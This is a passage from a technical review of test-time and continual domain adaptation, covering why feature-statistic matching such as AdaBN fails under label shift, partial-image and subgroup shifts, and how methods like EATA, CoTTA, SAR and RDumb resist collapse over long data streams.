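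The same problem affects methods that retrain using the target data. One such method, reweighting, gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the permitted classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold on the source data is 0.7. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, where this classifier predicts 0. Reweighting concentrates training on the source examples in that range, which have label 1, so the retrained classifier predicts 1 there. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. Interleaving the inputs as before makes both cases consistent with covariate shift.

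These results describe the worst case, where labels are chosen to defeat the learner. Fog and sensor noise do not produce labels this way, so the results do not imply that adaptation usually fails. They show that assuming covariate shift alone cannot justify a method, particularly for photographs, where the same input almost never occurs twice. Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under much stronger assumptions the required sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of those settings, however, most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, so such data can provably help.

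### Testing AdaBN on different shifts

If the general assumptions are too weak, the success of matching must depend on more specific properties of the shift and the network. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, looked for these properties by testing AdaBN, which replaces the stored normalization statistics with those of the target data. They used ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a 40-layer network for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet pictures. They computed the statistics from the whole target set, separately for each corruption and severity, to avoid noisy estimates from small batches.

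The table gives accuracy (%). In the last column, the statistics come from images with the same random crops and flips as in training, but the predictions are for the unaltered images. Stylized ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs with changed textures and styles.

| Test set | Unadapted | AdaBN | AdaBN with training alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
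| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

AdaBN helps on every corrupted or restyled set and hurts on every set of ordinary photographs. Burns and Steinhardt constructed three kinds of shift that make AdaBN fail, and illustrated each with a small numerical example and a test on images.

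### Changed class frequencies

In the numerical example, a feature has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 for the negative class and +2 for the positive class. The classes are equally common in the source data, so the overall mean and the best threshold are both 0. The error is 2.3%, the probability that a normal variable lies more than two standard deviations to one side of its mean.

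In the target data, seven eighths of the examples are negative. Nothing else has changed, so the frozen classifier still has an error of 2.3%. The overall mean is now 7/8 × (−2) + 1/8 × 2 = −1.5. Matching the means adds 1.5 to every value, which moves the centres of the negative and positive classes to −0.5 and 3.5. About 30.9% of negative examples now lie above the threshold and almost no positive ones lie below it, so the total error is 7/8 × 30.9%, or 27%.

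Matching the variance as well makes no difference here, because stretching the values around 0 does not move any of them across 0. Matching every percentile would be worse, because it would put exactly half of the target values above the threshold when only an eighth are positive, for an error of 37.5%. A more exact match therefore does more damage when the class frequencies have changed.

To test this on images, Burns and Steinhardt applied AdaBN to subsets of CIFAR-10-C that contained only some of the ten classes, while the network could still predict any of them. Accuracy fell as they removed classes and was below 50% when only one class remained.

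Late layers caused most of this damage. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers, accuracy remained high even with a single class. Keeping them in the first 16 layers did not help. This is probably because early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, while late layers respond to class-specific patterns. A batch of dogs therefore has fairly normal statistics in the early layers and unusual ones in the late layers. The difference between keeping the statistics in late and early layers was smaller on TinyImageNet-C.

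An operator who expects an uneven mix of classes could therefore adapt only the early layers, though this may not suit every network. On balanced data, Mehrbod and colleagues got better results with a vision transformer when they corrected only its later half than when they corrected all of it.

### Shifts confined to part of the image

Batch normalization uses one mean and one variance for all positions in a channel, so correcting a shift that affects only some positions also changes the others.

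Suppose a channel has two positions and the classes are balanced. The value at the first position is centred at 2 for negative examples and 6 for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts "positive" above 4. The value at the second averages 4 and contains no information about the class. If something then covers the second position, its value is always 0. Without correction, the classifier's error remains 2.3%, because it never used that position. But the mean over both positions has fallen from 4 to 2. AdaBN maps the new mean to the old one, so a value of 2 at the first position becomes 4. This puts the centre of the negative class on the threshold, so half of all negative examples are misclassified and the total error rises to 25%. Rescaling by the variance cannot prevent this, because AdaBN always maps the target mean to the source mean.

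The image test added black borders a quarter as wide as the picture, which left the central 25% of its area visible. The unadapted network's accuracy fell to 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on TinyImageNet, and AdaBN lowered it further, to 52.5% and 11.8%. Burns and Steinhardt examined activations in an early and a middle layer and found that, in the centre of the image, the unadapted values were closer to normal than the corrected ones. AdaBN had rescaled the whole channel to compensate for the border, which distorted the part containing the object.

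Borders are common in practice, for instance in letterboxed video or scans with empty margins. Methods such as ActMAD, which keep separate statistics for each position, should be less vulnerable to borders, but Burns and Steinhardt did not test any.

### Shifts confined to some examples

A class can also contain distinct groups of examples whose proportions change. Suppose half of the negative examples in the source data are centred at −9 and half at −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. In the target data, three quarters are centred at −9 and one quarter at −1. The frozen classifier's error on negative examples falls from 7.9% to 4.0%, because it almost never misclassifies the group at −9.

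The mean of the negative class, however, has moved from −5 to −7, and its variance has fallen from 17 to 13. Restoring the original values moves the group at −1 to (−1 + 7) × √(17/13) − 5 = 1.86, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, and the error on negative examples rises to 24%. Knowing every label and aligning each class separately would give the same result, because this calculation already matches the negative class on its own.

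Burns and Steinhardt found a real case by accident when AdaBN lowered accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set from 94.8% to 92.8%. During training, random cropping had left a black strip along the edge of some images. Some first-layer filters respond strongly to such strips, which produced a separate peak in their activations. Test images have no strips, so the peak disappears and the mean changes. AdaBN then shifts all the other activations to compensate, although they were already correct. Computing the statistics on cropped images restored the lost accuracy.

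The same precaution raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 60.9% to 63.8%, slightly above the unadapted network. Part of AdaBN's poor accuracy on natural photographs therefore comes from a mismatch that the operator can fix. But the precaution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.6 points and on Stylized ImageNet by 1.8.

Mixed corruptions are a more common example of this failure, because no single mean and variance suits both foggy and noisy images. Schneider and colleagues found almost no benefit from matching on such mixtures.

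### The shift that matching removes exactly

All three failures break one condition. AdaBN undoes a shift exactly if it changes every activation $x$ in a channel to

$$\hat{x} = a\,x + b, \qquad a > 0$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for all examples and all positions. If the mean and standard deviation were $\mu$ and $\sigma$ before the shift, they are $a\mu + b$ and $a\sigma$ after it. Normalizing with the new values gives $(ax + b - a\mu - b)/(a\sigma) = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, as before the shift.

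Real corruptions also add noise, which the correction cannot remove. If fog reduces contrast to a fifth of normal ($a = 0.2$), restoring the contrast multiplies everything by about 5, so noise of 0.1 becomes about 0.5. Burns and Steinhardt prove a bound on the remaining error that depends on the size of the noise relative to $a$.

Many corruptions seem to scale and offset a network's features by roughly the same amount in every image. Burns and Steinhardt give the example of a network that has learned to associate green with frogs. If every image becomes greener, a moderate amount of green is no longer evidence of a frog, and subtracting the new mean accounts for this. Blur weakens the response of filters that detect edges, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation strengthens it again.

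These examples involve colour, contrast and texture, which image classifiers rely on heavily. Burns and Steinhardt therefore compare AdaBN to style transfer, since matching normalization statistics between two pictures can also give one the style of the other. A new viewpoint or an unusual kind of chair may leave the channel means almost unchanged, so AdaBN has little to correct. The results in the table fit this account, as do the small gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues found a similar division for CLIP, where updating normalization layers worked best on corruptions.

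Matching raised accuracy on Stylized ImageNet only from 7.1% to 10.2%. Burns and Steinhardt report this as a relative improvement of 43%, which makes the gain look like stronger support for matching than it is. Matching improved calibration more on this dataset, lowering the expected calibration error from 30.9% to 12.9%.

### How large a shift must be before recentring helps

Even a shift that matching could remove exactly may not be worth correcting if the batch is small, because the estimated mean is noisy. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, calculated where the benefit begins in a model with one feature and two equally common classes:

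$$X = \delta + \mu Y + \epsilon$$

Here $Y$ is +1 or −1, $\mu$ is the distance of each class centre from the midpoint, $\epsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the shift. The operator can keep the source threshold at 0 or move it to the mean of $n$ unlabelled target values.

If the operator keeps the threshold, the error is

$$R_K(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta+\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

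where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error is 2.3% without a shift, 8.0% at $\delta = 1$ and 25% at $\delta = 2$.

Recentring removes $\delta$ but puts the threshold slightly off the true midpoint, by the sampling error $e$ of the batch mean. This does as much harm as a shift of size $e$, so the expected error after recentring is the average of $R_K(e)$, regardless of $\delta$. Since $R_K$ rises steadily with the size of the shift, recentring and keeping the threshold are equally good at exactly one critical size, $\delta_c$. Recentring is better only for shifts larger than this.

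To find $\delta_c$, note that $R_K$ is symmetric around 0. For small displacements it therefore grows with the square, as $R_K(t) \approx R_K(0) + c\,t^2$ for some constant $c$. Keeping the threshold adds about $c\,\delta^2$ to the error. Recentring adds $c$ times the average of $e^2$, which is the variance of the batch mean, $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$. Setting the two equal cancels $c$ and gives

$$\delta_c \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n}}$$

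This is the standard error of the batch mean, so recentring is worthwhile once the shift exceeds the typical error in estimating it. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the critical shift is 0.79 for 8 samples, 0.40 for 32 and 0.20 for 128. If nothing has shifted, recentring on 8 samples raises the error rate from 2.3% to 5.8%.

Most of the noise arises because a random batch may contain more examples of one class than of the other. This imbalance contributes $\mu^2 = 4$ of the total variance $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 5$. If every batch had equal numbers of both classes, only $\sigma^2$ would remain, and the critical shift for 8 samples would be about 0.35 instead of 0.79.

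Jhawar and Wang compare only the two extreme options. At the critical shift, moving the threshold halfway to the batch mean would roughly halve the additional error of either option. When the batch is small and the size of the shift is uncertain, this is a reason to blend source and target statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did.

### One mean, two opposite corrections

A larger batch reduces noise, but it does not help if the mean has moved because of label shift. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive examples, and suppose the two classes have stayed at $-\mu$ and $+\mu$. The overall mean is $\mu(2\pi - 1)$, while the best threshold is

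$$t^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\,\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When most examples are negative, the mean falls below 0, but the best threshold rises above 0 because a positive prediction then needs stronger evidence. The directions reverse when most examples are positive. In the example from Burns and Steinhardt, with $\pi = 1/8$, the mean is −1.5 and the best threshold is +0.49. Leaving the threshold at 0 gives an error of 2.3%. Recentring moves it to −1.5 and raises the error to 27%, whereas moving it to +0.49 would lower the error to 1.4%. The class-frequency correction of Saerens and colleagues moves the threshold to +0.49 if it has the right frequencies.

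A mean of −1.5 could also come from both classes shifting by −1.5. The table gives the error under each explanation, for a batch large enough to make sampling noise negligible.

| Why the mean is −1.5 | Keep the threshold at 0 | Recentre it at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes moved by −1.5 | 15.4% | 2.3% |
| Seven eighths of the examples are negative | 2.3% | 27.0% |

An operator who knows only the mean therefore cannot choose correctly, however many samples there are. Here the variance would show which shift occurred, since it is 5 if both classes moved and 2.75 if their frequencies changed. Jhawar and Wang present recentring as a theoretical device rather than a model of every adaptation method.

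Correcting a mean can do much less damage in real networks, which have hundreds of features and often many classes. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) estimates a drift, including its mean, in the feature directions that most affect the head's output, and subtracts it. On data without covariate shift, the corrected model's accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of the unadapted model's. This fits the finding that NEO can learn a useful correction from images of a single class. With 1,000 classes, a moderate change in class frequencies probably moves the mean far less than in the two-class example.

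### Brain-signal models

Most of this evidence comes from images, where artificial corruptions produce the kind of shift that matching handles well. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, is a harder test because signals differ between patients, devices and electrode positions, and hospitals often cannot share their training data. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) introduces NeuroAdapt-Bench, a benchmark for this setting.

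They tested four large pretrained networks: CBraMod, TFM-Tokenizer and two sizes of REVE. For each of five datasets, they froze the pretrained network and trained a small classifier on top of it with labelled data, then adapted the combined model to unlabelled recordings from other patients. They compared Tent and SHOT, which update the network by gradient descent, with T3A, which only replaces the class templates in the last layer. They ran each combination with five random seeds and batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. They used the methods' default settings because tuning them for each dataset would have required labels for the new patients' recordings.

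The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four networks. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy within each class, averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset and task | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUEV, types of EEG event | −19.3 | −10.5 | +5.3 |
| TUAB, abnormal recordings | −20.8 | −13.4 | −1.7 |
| CHB-MIT, seizures | −2.0 | +0.2 | +11.1 |
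| SleepEDF-78, sleep stages | −18.2 | −26.1 | −1.5 |
| EarEEG, sleep stages from electrodes in the ear | −2.9 | −3.8 | +2.6 |

Lee and colleagues made 180 comparisons between adapted and unadapted models, using three performance measures for every combination of method, network and dataset. Performance changed by a statistically significant amount in 145 of them, worsening in 128 and improving in 17. On SleepEDF-78, both Tent and SHOT reduced CBraMod's balanced accuracy from 51.4% to about 20%, which is chance level for five sleep stages.

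The size of the shift does not explain the pattern. Tent lost about 20 points on both TUEV and TUAB, where the main difference was between patients because the pretraining data of all four networks included both datasets. It lost only 3 points on EarEEG, which differs most from the pretraining data, although the unadapted models were already weak there and had less accuracy to lose.

T3A was much steadier, but how much it helped depended on the measure. On CHB-MIT, it raised REVE-Base's balanced accuracy from 55.2% to 74.1%, the largest improvement in the benchmark, but AUC, which measures ranking, rose only from 84.3% to 85.3%. The model had already ranked the recordings fairly well, so T3A probably helped mainly by making it predict the rare class more often. On SleepEDF-78, balanced accuracy hardly changed, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance,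 fell by 0.13 to 0.23 for every network. This suggests that T3A often made networks more accurate on rare classes but less accurate on common ones.

SHOT's effect also depended on the network. It changed TFM-Tokenizer's balanced accuracy by at most 3 points on any dataset but lowered REVE-Large's by 42 points on SleepEDF-78. Unlike the other networks, which use continuous values, TFM-Tokenizer converts signals into discrete tokens. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this caused the difference.

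They also don't explain why Tent and SHOT failed. Uneven classes are a plausible cause, since SHOT's loss rewards evenly spread predictions and Tent's loss doesn't prevent one class from dominating. The default settings are another, because step sizes that suit image networks may be too large for these models. Noise from small batches is less likely. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 should halve the sampling error of an estimated mean, but it reduced the losses only in some cases and gave no consistent gains.

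## Keeping adaptation stable over long and changing streams

Continual adaptation can reduce a model's accuracy even on corruptions where adaptation usually helps, because each update relies on predictions from a model that earlier updates have changed. The risk grows with the length of the stream, so a method that works in a short test can still fail in longer use.

### How errors accumulate

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write an update as the sum of two steps:

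$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + d_n + \epsilon_n$$

Here $d_n$ is the step that correct labels would have produced, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error that wrong predictions add. These errors can build up over time instead of cancelling out, as many would if they were independent. Suppose one update makes a model slightly too likely to predict "dog". The model then labels more cats as dogs, and the next error pushes the weights further in the same direction.

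Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, ran Tent on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, without resets. Tent had lower error than recomputing normalization statistics on the first three corruptions, by 4.9 points on the first. It did worse on all the others, and on the last its error was 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for recomputed statistics. Performance can also decline slowly. On street scenes that cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow, Tent's pixel-labelling score on the fog scenes fell from 69.0 in the first round to 61.8 in the last. The unadapted model scored 69.1 on them in every round.

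Unstable adaptation ends in collapse, where the model predicts one or a few classes for almost every input. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this in a group-normalized ResNet-50 on noisy images in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. At medium noise severity, entropy minimization worked well and the gradients stayed steady in size. At the highest severity, the gradients suddenly grew, the model started assigning every image to the same class, and the gradients then shrank to almost zero. A collapsed model is fully confident, so its entropy is already minimal and the remaining gradient is too small to reverse the collapse.

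*The Entropy Enigma* (Press et al., 2024) explains why entropy minimization first raises accuracy and then lowers it. The early steps move the features of test images closer to those of training images, but after many steps the features move far away. In the Tent experiments, however, features moved away from those of clean images while accuracy was still rising, so this explanation may not fit every network.

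Adaptation does not always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in Tent, EATA or recomputed statistics over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C with six alternating corruptions. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that corruption returned after 160 other batches. Whether a method collapses seems to depend largely on the number of updates. In Wang and Fink's experiments on ImageNet-C streams, which used 5,000 images per corruption, Tent still beat recomputed statistics. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used 50,000 images per corruption in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, and Tent's accuracy fell to 0% on both clean and corrupted images after the first three corruptions. Collapse also occurs with text. In *CTTA-T* (2025), all the earlier methods tested collapsed on long sequences of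 difficult text tasks.

### Small batches, runs of one class and mixed conditions

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly alike, so a batch of 64 frames contains much less information than 64 unrelated images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, express this as an effective batch size:

$$B_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{B}{C}, \qquad C = 1 + \frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}$$

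The mixing parameter $\varrho$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the dependence fades. Knowing the stream so far can change the probability of any event $i$ steps later by at most $\varrho^i$. Independent images have $\varrho = 0$ and $C = 1$. At $\varrho = 0.25$, $C$ is 5, so a batch of 64 images carries as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the sampling error of its average gradient is 2.2 times as large as it would be if all 64 were independent. At $\varrho = 0.81$, $C$ is 37, and the same batch carries less information than two independent images. The formula for $C$ comes from an upper limit on the variance, so the real loss of information may be smaller.

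Runs of one class also bias the updates, and a larger batch does not fix this. Zhou and colleagues measured the bias on ImageNet-C using the inner product between the gradients of the entropy and the true loss. Sun and colleagues had used a similar inner product to explain test-time training. Dividing the inner product by the squared length of the true-loss gradient gives the alignment in the table, which is positive when a small step lowers both the entropy and the true loss. A lower concentration means longer runs of the same class.

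| Concentration | Alignment | Tent's change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed classes | +0.171 | +14.66 | 15 |
| 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 | 15 |
| 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 | 12 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 |

Small batches do similar damage. On severe Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of images correctly without adaptation and 0.1% with Tent when images arrived one at a time. Niu and colleagues raised this to 28.1% by computing each update on a sliding window of the latest 32 images. A window helps less when neighbouring images show the same object. Niu and colleagues also shuffled all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. At medium severity, Tent raised accuracy from 39.8% to 41.5%, but at the highest severity it lowered it from 18.0% to 2.3%.

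Batch normalization is a common cause, because all three conditions distort its statistics. Niu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with group or layer normalization were more stable in all three, but still sometimes collapsed, particularly under severe shifts. Replacing batch normalization therefore does not remove the feedback from wrong predictions.

### Choosing which images may update the model

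EATA, from the 2022 paper by Niu and colleagues, leaves out images that are likely to give bad or redundant gradients. It multiplies the entropy loss of each image $x$ by the weight

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{E_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < E_0 \text{ and } \cos(\hat y, m) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction $\hat y$, and $m$ is a moving average of earlier predictions. The entropy limit $E_0$ is 40% of the highest possible value, which is 2.76 for 1,000 classes. An image with an entropy of 0.76 then gets a weight of 7.4, one with 1.76 gets 2.7, and one with 3 gets none. The second condition skips images whose predictions resemble the average. During a run of dogs the average leans towards "dog", so further dogs should contribute less.

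On severe Gaussian noise, the entropy filter lowered the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the similarity filter lowered it to 65.0%, and only 19,121 of the 50,000 images needed a gradient. Running time fell less, from 113 to 102 seconds, because every image still needs a forward pass. In the mixed stream at the highest severity, EATA reached 26.6% accuracy, compared with 2.3% for Tent.

A confident prediction can still be based on the wrong evidence. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examined Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird during training but often misleads at test time. In the combination of bird and background where the network did worst, the most confident quarter of its predictions was the least accurate, and an entropy filter would have selected those images.

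Entropy cannot separate images that help adaptation from images that harm it. Suppose a linear classifier has two features, shape and background, each with a weight of 3. Images with values (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) both get a logit of 3.6, and so the same entropy. An entropy step moves the weights in the direction of the image's features. Suppose also that the positive class in the target data averages 0.5 more on shape than the negative class but 0.8 less on background. A step on the first image then raises the positive class's average logit relative to the negative class's, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, while a step on the second lowers it, since 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.7.

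The method in the paper, DeYO (Destroy Your Object), therefore tests whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them to get $x'$, and measures how far the probability of the original prediction falls:

$$\mathrm{PLPD}(x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x')$$

If shuffling lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.95 to 0.30, the score is 0.65 and shape probably mattered to the prediction. If the probability only falls to 0.90, the network was probably relying on colour or texture. DeYO updates the model on images with low entropy and a high score, and gives the clearest cases more weight.

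On Waterbirds, earlier methods had lower worst-group accuracy than the unadapted model, while DeYO had higher. On ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour is similarly misleading, only DeYO had a worst-group accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. DeYO's test suits objects with a characteristic shape, but it could reject good images in tasks where texture is the right evidence, such as recognizing types of tissue.

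### Limiting how far the weights move

EATA also penalizes changes to weights that matter for source data:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_q,\hat y_q)}{\partial \theta_i^{o}}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{o}$ is the original value of weight $i$. The weight's importance $\omega_i$, an estimate of its Fisher information, is the average squared derivative of the classification loss over $Q$ unshifted images, with the model's own predictions as labels. If the entropy loss had a constant gradient of magnitude $g$ with respect to the weight, the weight would drift forever without the penalty. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, it would settle at a distance of $g/(2\beta\omega_i)$ from its original value.

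With this penalty and no resets, EATA averaged 52.0% error over the ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, compared with 52.2% when it reset before each corruption. Its accuracy on clean images also stayed close to the original. But the penalty needs unshifted images. In *RDumb* (2023), Press and colleagues point out that the official code takes them from the clean ImageNet validation set, although the method is supposed to work without access to the training distribution. They also found that a vision transformer did worse with EATA than with no adaptation.

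CoTTA, the method from Wang, Fink and colleagues, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and updates all their weights:

1. The teacher predicts the classes of the current images. If the source model has low confidence in an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies.
2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's predictions.
3. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$, with $\theta' \leftarrow \beta\theta' + (1-\beta)\theta$ and $\beta$ typically 0.999.
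4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with a probability of 1%.

The averaging smooths out errors from individual batches. The random restoration resets each student weight to its source value about once every 100 updates, on average. On CIFAR-10-C, the continual error was 20.7% with Tent, 18.3% with the averaged teacher, 17.4% when altered copies were added, and 16.2% with the full CoTTA method. On the CIFAR-100-C sequence where Tent ended at 90.4%, CoTTA ended at 33.5%.

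The survey by Maharana and colleagues presents teacher-student methods as a way to prevent collapse, but Sójka and colleagues argue that an averaged teacher only delays it. After $n$ updates, the teacher's weights are

$$\theta'_n = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, the source weights $\theta_0$ make up half of the teacher after about 700 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from student weights trained partly on wrong labels.

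Their remedy is to set $\beta = 1$, so that the teacher keeps its source weights. The student can still learn, because it has to give consistent answers on altered images, and it often becomes more accurate than its teacher. They tested this using CoTTA's loss alone, without random restoration. On one pass through ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.3% with the averaged teacher and 28.8% with the fixed one. Over 20 passes, the figures were 7.9% and 31.3%. With complete CoTTA, $\beta = 0.9999$ gave better results than a fixed teacher over 20 passes but much worse results over 100, so the best setting depends on the length of the stream, which an operator may not know.

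A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, the full CoTTA method reached 52.8%, the best result of any method in that comparison, but only 35.4% with a fixed teacher.

SAR, from Niu and colleagues, limits the damage from a bad update by looking for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. If the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, an error of 0.1 in the weight adds 0.005 when $a = 1$ and 0.5 when $a = 100$. SAR minimizes the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

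$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(x;\theta+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta H}{\|\nabla_\theta H\|}$$

SAR first discards images with high entropy, as EATA does. It then temporarily shifts the weights by $\epsilon$, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unshifted weights, which takes two gradient computations instead of one. If the average entropy falls so low that it suggests collapse, SAR restores the original weights. On 20 passes of ImageNet-C, SAR reached 39.9% accuracy in tests by Sójka and colleagues, compared with 11.1% for Tent and 18.0% for the unadapted network. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) presents a successor that adds a penalty on the features, because controlling the predictions alone did not fully prevent collapse.

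### Balancing the images behind the statistics

NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) handle long runs of images from one class by changing which images the network uses to compute its normalization statistics. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed DA-TTA, both methods keep a memory of test images from different predicted classes. When the memory is full, new images replace those from over-represented classes. Both methods compute statistics from the stored images and blend them into a running average.

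Suppose a channel averages 3 on dogs and 0 on each of two other classes, and all three are equally common. The correct overall mean is 1. A batch of only dogs gives a mean of 3, but a memory with equal numbers of each class gives 1. NOTE also normalizes some activations with each image's own statistics, which other images can't distort. RoTTA's memory favors recent images with confident predictions, and the method adds a weight-averaged teacher like CoTTA's.

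The memory is balanced by predicted class, so if half the images stored as cats are really dogs, it is unbalanced without any sign of it. A collapsing model fills the memory with wrong labels. RoTTA's results over long streams are consistent with this weakness. Over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C, it reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, it reached only 13.2%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. The averaged teacher probably contributed to the low ImageNet-C result, since using a fixed teacher raised accuracy there to 32.9%.

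### Periodic resets and the tests of long streams

In 2023, Hao Zhao and colleagues questioned the field's comparisons with TTAB, a benchmark that includes shifts other than covariate shift. They found that results depend heavily on tuning and on the pretrained model, and that no method handled every common kind of shift. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, changing only the step size, to ten times the default, cut CoTTA's accuracy on 20 passes of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 4.1%.

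Results also depend on whether the method is reset at each change of corruption. In Wang and Fink's experiments on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error was 18.6% with these resets and 20.7% without them, while recomputed statistics gave 20.4%. Resetting at each change uses information that a deployed system seldom has. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) also found most methods less effective without resets, though CoTTA improved on the CIFAR sets.

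Press and colleagues built a longer test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. Almost every method they tried eventually did worse than the unadapted model. Their own deliberately simple method, RDumb, minimizes entropy with EATA's image filters and restores the source weights at fixed intervals. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

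Resets lower average accuracy only slightly if the model adapts quickly. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 20% to 40% over the first 100 batches after a reset and then stays there. Average accuracy is 39% with a reset every 1,000 batches and 35% with a reset every 200.

PeTTA (Hoang et al., 2024) addresses conditions that keep returning, such as day and night. Hoang and colleagues proved that adaptation can collapse in a simple model of two Gaussian classes. PeTTA therefore combines a balanced memory with penalties for drifting from the source model, and adjusts the teacher's averaging rate during use. It needs feature statistics from the source data.

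Sójka and colleagues compared these methods on five long streams with batches of 64. Four of the streams each repeat a dataset 20 times, and the fifth, CCC, does not repeat. AdaContrast trains the model to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC | Average of five streams |
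|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| Tent | 20.1 | 11.1 | 1.2 | 17.4 |
| EATA | 61.6 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 50.5 |
| SAR | 79.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 | 49.6 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 8.3 | 42.7 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 38.1 |
| PeTTA | 83.7 | 36.9 | 13.4 | 46.6 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 23.6 | 50.4 |
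| RDumb | 81.1 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 53.3 |

RDumb has the best average, although other methods beat it on individual streams. Recomputing the statistics on each batch, which carries nothing forward, beats CoTTA and RoTTA on average. PeTTA does well on the repeated corruptions it was built for but falls below the unadapted network on CCC. With batches of 10, however, RDumb averages 46.2%, slightly behind EATA at 47.6% and AdaContrast with a fixed teacher at 48.8%.

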